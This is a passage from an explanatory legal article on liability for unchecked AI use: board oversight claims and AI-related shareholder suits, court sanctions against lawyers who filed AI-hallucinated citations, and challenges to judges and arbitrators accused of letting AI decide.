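The evidence for such a claim often comes from the company's own files, which Delaware lets shareholders request before they sue. Mondaq reports that Regions, a bank that had paid a $50 million penalty and about $141 million to customers, gave a shareholder nearly 20,000 pages, and the oversight claims survived a motion to dismiss. Since 2025 the law has mostly limited such requests to formal records such as minutes and board papers. Minutes may no longer be the only record of a meeting, however. The law firm Sidley describes a recent Delaware case in which the court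 had both the official minutes and AI-generated transcripts of the same board meetings, and cited the transcripts when it assessed the directors' motives. A transcript in which a director says "let's not put the error rate in writing" would be very strong evidence of bad faith.

### Shareholder suits over AI

No court appears to have decided whether directors breached their duty to supervise by failing to oversee an AI system. Bongiorno, Perla and Lewis (2026), in *How Del. Courts Will Likely Evaluate AI Oversight Claims*, found no such ruling in Delaware by mid-May, and Law360's *Operational AI Washing* reported no final ruling in June. In 2024, a Delaware judge dismissed a related suit in which, according to Law360 (2024), a shareholder alleged that a telecommunications company had failed to stop its parent from centralising customer data to train AI. The suit failed because the shareholder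 had not shown that asking the board to sue would be futile, so the ruling has little bearing on how closely directors must supervise AI.

Shareholders filed several derivative suits about AI in 2026, mostly over how companies had trained their models:

- **Adobe**, 24 April: a shareholder sued the chief executive and 13 other current and former officers and directors after copyright holders had sued the company, according to The D&O Diary (2026), a blog about directors' liability.
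- **Microsoft**, 30 June: the suit alleges that directors knowingly allowed copyright infringement, as The D&O Diary reports.
- **Apple**, August: the suit also alleges the knowing use of copyrighted works, according to Law360's *Apple Hit With Derivative Suit Over AI Copyright Infringement*.
- **Alphabet**, 11 November: the suit accuses 13 directors and officers of training AI on pirated works and collecting people's voiceprints without consent. Bot Mutiny's *Alphabet Shareholder Sues Pichai, Page, Brin and Board Over AI Training* (2026) reports the allegation that they followed an "ask forgiveness not approval" model.

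These plaintiffs mainly accuse directors of choosing an illegal strategy, not of failing to notice a problem. If they can prove that, bad faith is easy to show. But a win would not establish how closely a board must watch software that decides claims or job applications. It might not settle Delaware law either, because directors' duties depend on the state where the company is incorporated, and Microsoft is incorporated in Washington and Apple in California.

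A derivative suit against UnitedHealth's leaders is closer to the subject. The shareholders, who include Rhode Island's public pension fund, filed an amended complaint in Minnesota on 7 August 2026. Tozzi and Voreacos (2026), in *UnitedHealth Investor Suit Alleges Security, Governance Lapses*, report that the complaint accuses the board of ignoring risks for years and the company of shutting down an internal audit programme that had found problems in its Medicare billing. They add that the shareholder suits against UnitedHealth broadly allege, among other things, that it wrongly denied care. If the audit allegation is true, the board's situation resembles that of the board that received quarterly warnings, although the allegation concerns billing and not nH Predict. UnitedHealth declined to comment.

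Suits over exaggerated or misleading statements about AI are more common and further advanced, but the plaintiffs must prove that somebody misled investors, whether or not the board supervised the AI. Investors in CVS allege that it concealed how much of its profit came from using AI. In August 2026 a federal judge in New York let part of that case proceed on the theory that CVS had told "actionable half-truths", according to Law360's *CVS Must Face Investor Claims Over AI Use Omissions*. In Delaware, Chancellor Kathaleen McCormick granted partial summary judgment in a fraud case about AI capabilities. Bloomberg Law's *Chancery Rejects AI Washing and Hype in Fraud Case* (2026) concludes that a company could be liable for fraud if it attracts investment by presenting AI as a working product when it isn't.

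Companies have reasons to supervise their AI without waiting for a Delaware ruling. Sidley's *When “The Devil Made Me Do It” Is Not a Defense* (2026) draws lessons about human oversight, prompt wording and record-keeping from the humanities grants case.

### Why a lawyer's signature matters

Courts have ruled on unchecked AI output far more often in the legal profession than in any other. This is probably because lawyers' errors are easier to catch, not because lawyers are unusually careless. When a lawyer cites a case that does not exist, the opposing lawyer has every reason to look it up and can do so in a minute, while a patient whose insurer refuses a claim has no comparable way to check the decision.

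Discussions of lawyers' duty to supervise AI usually start with *Mata v. Avianca*, decided in New York on 22 June 2023. Roberto Mata had sued the airline over a knee injury from a serving cart. One of his lawyers did the research with ChatGPT, which produced several fake court decisions, and a colleague signed the filing without looking them up. When the judge asked for copies of the decisions, the lawyers supplied fake text that also came from ChatGPT. According to Vaquill AI, a legal data company, the judge imposed a $5,000 penalty and found that both lawyers had acted in bad faith, citing their "acts of conscious avoidance" and false statements to the court.

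Under Rule 11 of the federal court rules, a lawyer who signs a filing certifies that, after reasonable inquiry, its legal arguments have support in existing law or a serious case for changing it. In 1989 the US Supreme Court described this as a personal responsibility that the signer cannot delegate, so it still applies when a trainee, a client or a program did the research. The court does not need to attribute a false citation to anyone, because the lawyer's own wrong was to vouch for it without checking. Rule 11 does not usually require bad faith, although the judge in *Mata* looked for it because he was acting on his own initiative.

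The insurer's employee also approves things she has not read, but she does not certify anything to the policyholder by doing so. The policyholder would normally have to sue the company rather than her.

In England, the High Court considered the duties of supervisors in *Ayinde* (June 2025), which dealt with two cases together. In one, a junior barrister had cited five non-existent cases in a dispute over housing for a homeless man. In the other, a solicitor had relied on his client's own research, and 18 of the 45 citations were to cases that did not exist. The court held that lawyers who use AI for research must check the results against authoritative sources, and that lawyers who rely on someone else's research have the same duty. It also said that heads of chambers and managing partners must take practical steps to make sure everyone in their organisation complies, and warned that in future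 cases it would ask whether they had. The court referred lawyers to their regulators, but decided not to start contempt proceedings against the barrister, though it thought there were grounds to.

This resembles the *Caremark* duty in requiring senior people to have a system. However, a managing partner who makes an honest but weak effort can still face professional discipline, while a Delaware director who does the same will probably escape liability.

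American courts imposed a wide range of sanctions in 2026:

| Case | Date | Result |
|---|---|---|
| *Fletcher v. Experian* (Fifth Circuit) | February | $2,500 |
| *Couvrette v. Wisnovsky* (Oregon) | March, after an earlier order in December 2025 | $110,204.38 in total |
| *Lnu v. Blanche* (Ninth Circuit) | June | $2,500 each and a six-month suspension from practising before that court |
| Arleesha Wilson (Ohio Supreme Court) | November | Indefinite suspension, also for unrelated misconduct |

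The lawyers' honesty afterwards explains part of the difference. Vaquill AI reports that the judges in both *Fletcher* and *Lnu* thought lighter sanctions might have been enough if the lawyers had been open about the problem. When a federal court asked Wilson for four cases she had cited, she sent 1,395 pages that did not include them, according to Court News Ohio's *Attorney Suspended for Fake AI Cases, Other Ethics Violations* (2026). She admitted using AI only when the judge questioned her. In a Delaware federal case, a judge found that three lawyers had broken the conduct rules but fined only two of them $3,000. Law360's *2 Attys Fined For AI Citation Errors But Local Counsel Spared* reports that the third took responsibility even though he had received the brief at the last minute. He still had a duty to check it despite its late arrival.

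Specialist legal software doesn't remove the duty either. In April 2026, in a case involving a lawyer who had used CoCounsel, an AI tool made for lawyers, the Sixth Circuit warned that the risk remains even with tools from trusted legal publishers. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) cites a 2025 study by Varun Magesh and colleagues, which found that leading legal research tools gave false information 17% to 33% of the time. Newer tools may have a lower error rate, but a lawyer can avoid relying on that rate by checking every citation.

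Damien Charlotin, a French lawyer and data scientist, maintains *AI Hallucination Cases*, the best-known count of such rulings. On 10 October 2026 it listed 2,184 worldwide, 1,492 of them American. Vaquill AI found that American entries involving lawyers rose from 4 in 2023 and 14 in 2024 to 207 in 2025 and 361 in 2026 up to early October. People representing themselves account for 885 American entries, more than lawyers do.

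The total includes warnings, and only 116 of the 587 American entries involving lawyers record a professional sanction. It leaves out false citations that nobody noticed, so it does not measure how often lawyers file them.

### A judge accused of letting AI decide

T. Matthew Phillips, a California lawyer representing himself in a Nevada family court, filed five motions that Judge Mari Parlade denied together as frivolous. According to Yona's *No Can Sue*, Parlade said the motions lacked a heading that the local rules require, "MEMORANDUM OF POINTS AND AUTHORITIES". Phillips says the heading was there, but not in capital letters. He concluded that an AI system had read the motions and that Parlade had not checked its work, and he sued her in federal court.

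Even if Phillips is right about the heading, this is weak evidence, because a hurried clerk or an ordinary case-sensitive text search could have missed it. He also had a poor record as a plaintiff. The U.S. District Court for the District of Nevada noted in its *Order to Show Cause* (2025) that this was at least his tenth federal case over alleged misconduct connected with the state courts, and that he had won none of them.

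On 12 August 2026 Judge Gloria Navarro dismissed *Phillips v. Parlade* without deciding whether Parlade had used AI. Judges have absolute immunity from claims for damages over their judicial acts, even malicious ones, unless they clearly had no jurisdiction. Phillips argued that a ruling made "without any discretionary human thought" could not be a judicial act. Navarro instead considered the type of act, reasoning that issuing a ruling is "clearly a normal judicial function" and that the dispute concerned a case before Parlade (quoted in Berman 2026, *Absolute Judicial Immunity Applies*).

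In the Australian tax case *Pintarich*, the majority held that a decision requires a mental process, and Phillips argued something similar. But judicial immunity has a different purpose. If a litigant could overcome immunity by alleging that the judge had not really thought about the case, almost anyone who lost could sue and demand to question the judge about her reasoning.

The ruling bars a claim for damages but does not endorse judges using AI this way. Phillips's main remedy was to appeal or to ask a higher court for a writ, an order correcting the lower court. Neither would require him to prove that Parlade used AI. If his motions contained the required heading, her stated reason was wrong whether a person or a program had read them, although a higher court might still find the motions frivolous. A litigant can also ask a judge to reconsider or step aside, or complain to the state's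 judicial conduct commission, which can discipline the judge but cannot change the ruling.

A remedy is harder to get when AI made a decision that looks reasonable. This matters less on questions of law, because an appeal court decides them afresh. But appeal judges usually defer to the trial judge's discretion on questions such as how to divide a child's time between two parents. They have no reason to defer if no judge exercised that discretion. A parent would need evidence that the judge didn't, and courts almost never let litigants investigate how a judge reached a decision.

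For now, most limits on judges' use of AI come from guidance and criticism. Texas Bar Practice's *Responsible AI Use for Judges* says that judges "remain solely responsible for their decisions". In February 2026 the Fifth Circuit commented on a trial judge who had told the Wall Street Journal that he used AI for parts of a case about Texas election law. The court quoted a senator's view that AI "must not be a substitute for legal judgment", according to The Volokh Conspiracy's *Fifth Circuit Comments on District Judge's Discussion of Using AI* (2026).

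People who agree to arbitration, in which a private decision-maker replaces the court, have even less protection, because courts generally cannot overturn an award just because the arbitrator got the facts or the law wrong. In *LaPaglia v. Valve*, a man asked a federal court in California to cancel an award that he believed AI had written. His best evidence was that the award relied on untrue facts that nobody had presented to the arbitrator. He also cited ChatGPT's opinion that the award was probably AI-generated, which is much weaker evidence. The court dismissed the case on procedural grounds, as The Volokh Conspiracy's *Iffy Claim That Arbitrator "Outsourc[ed] His Adjudicative Role to Artificial Intelligence" Dismissed* (2025) reports, so it did not decide whether an arbitrator may let software write the award.
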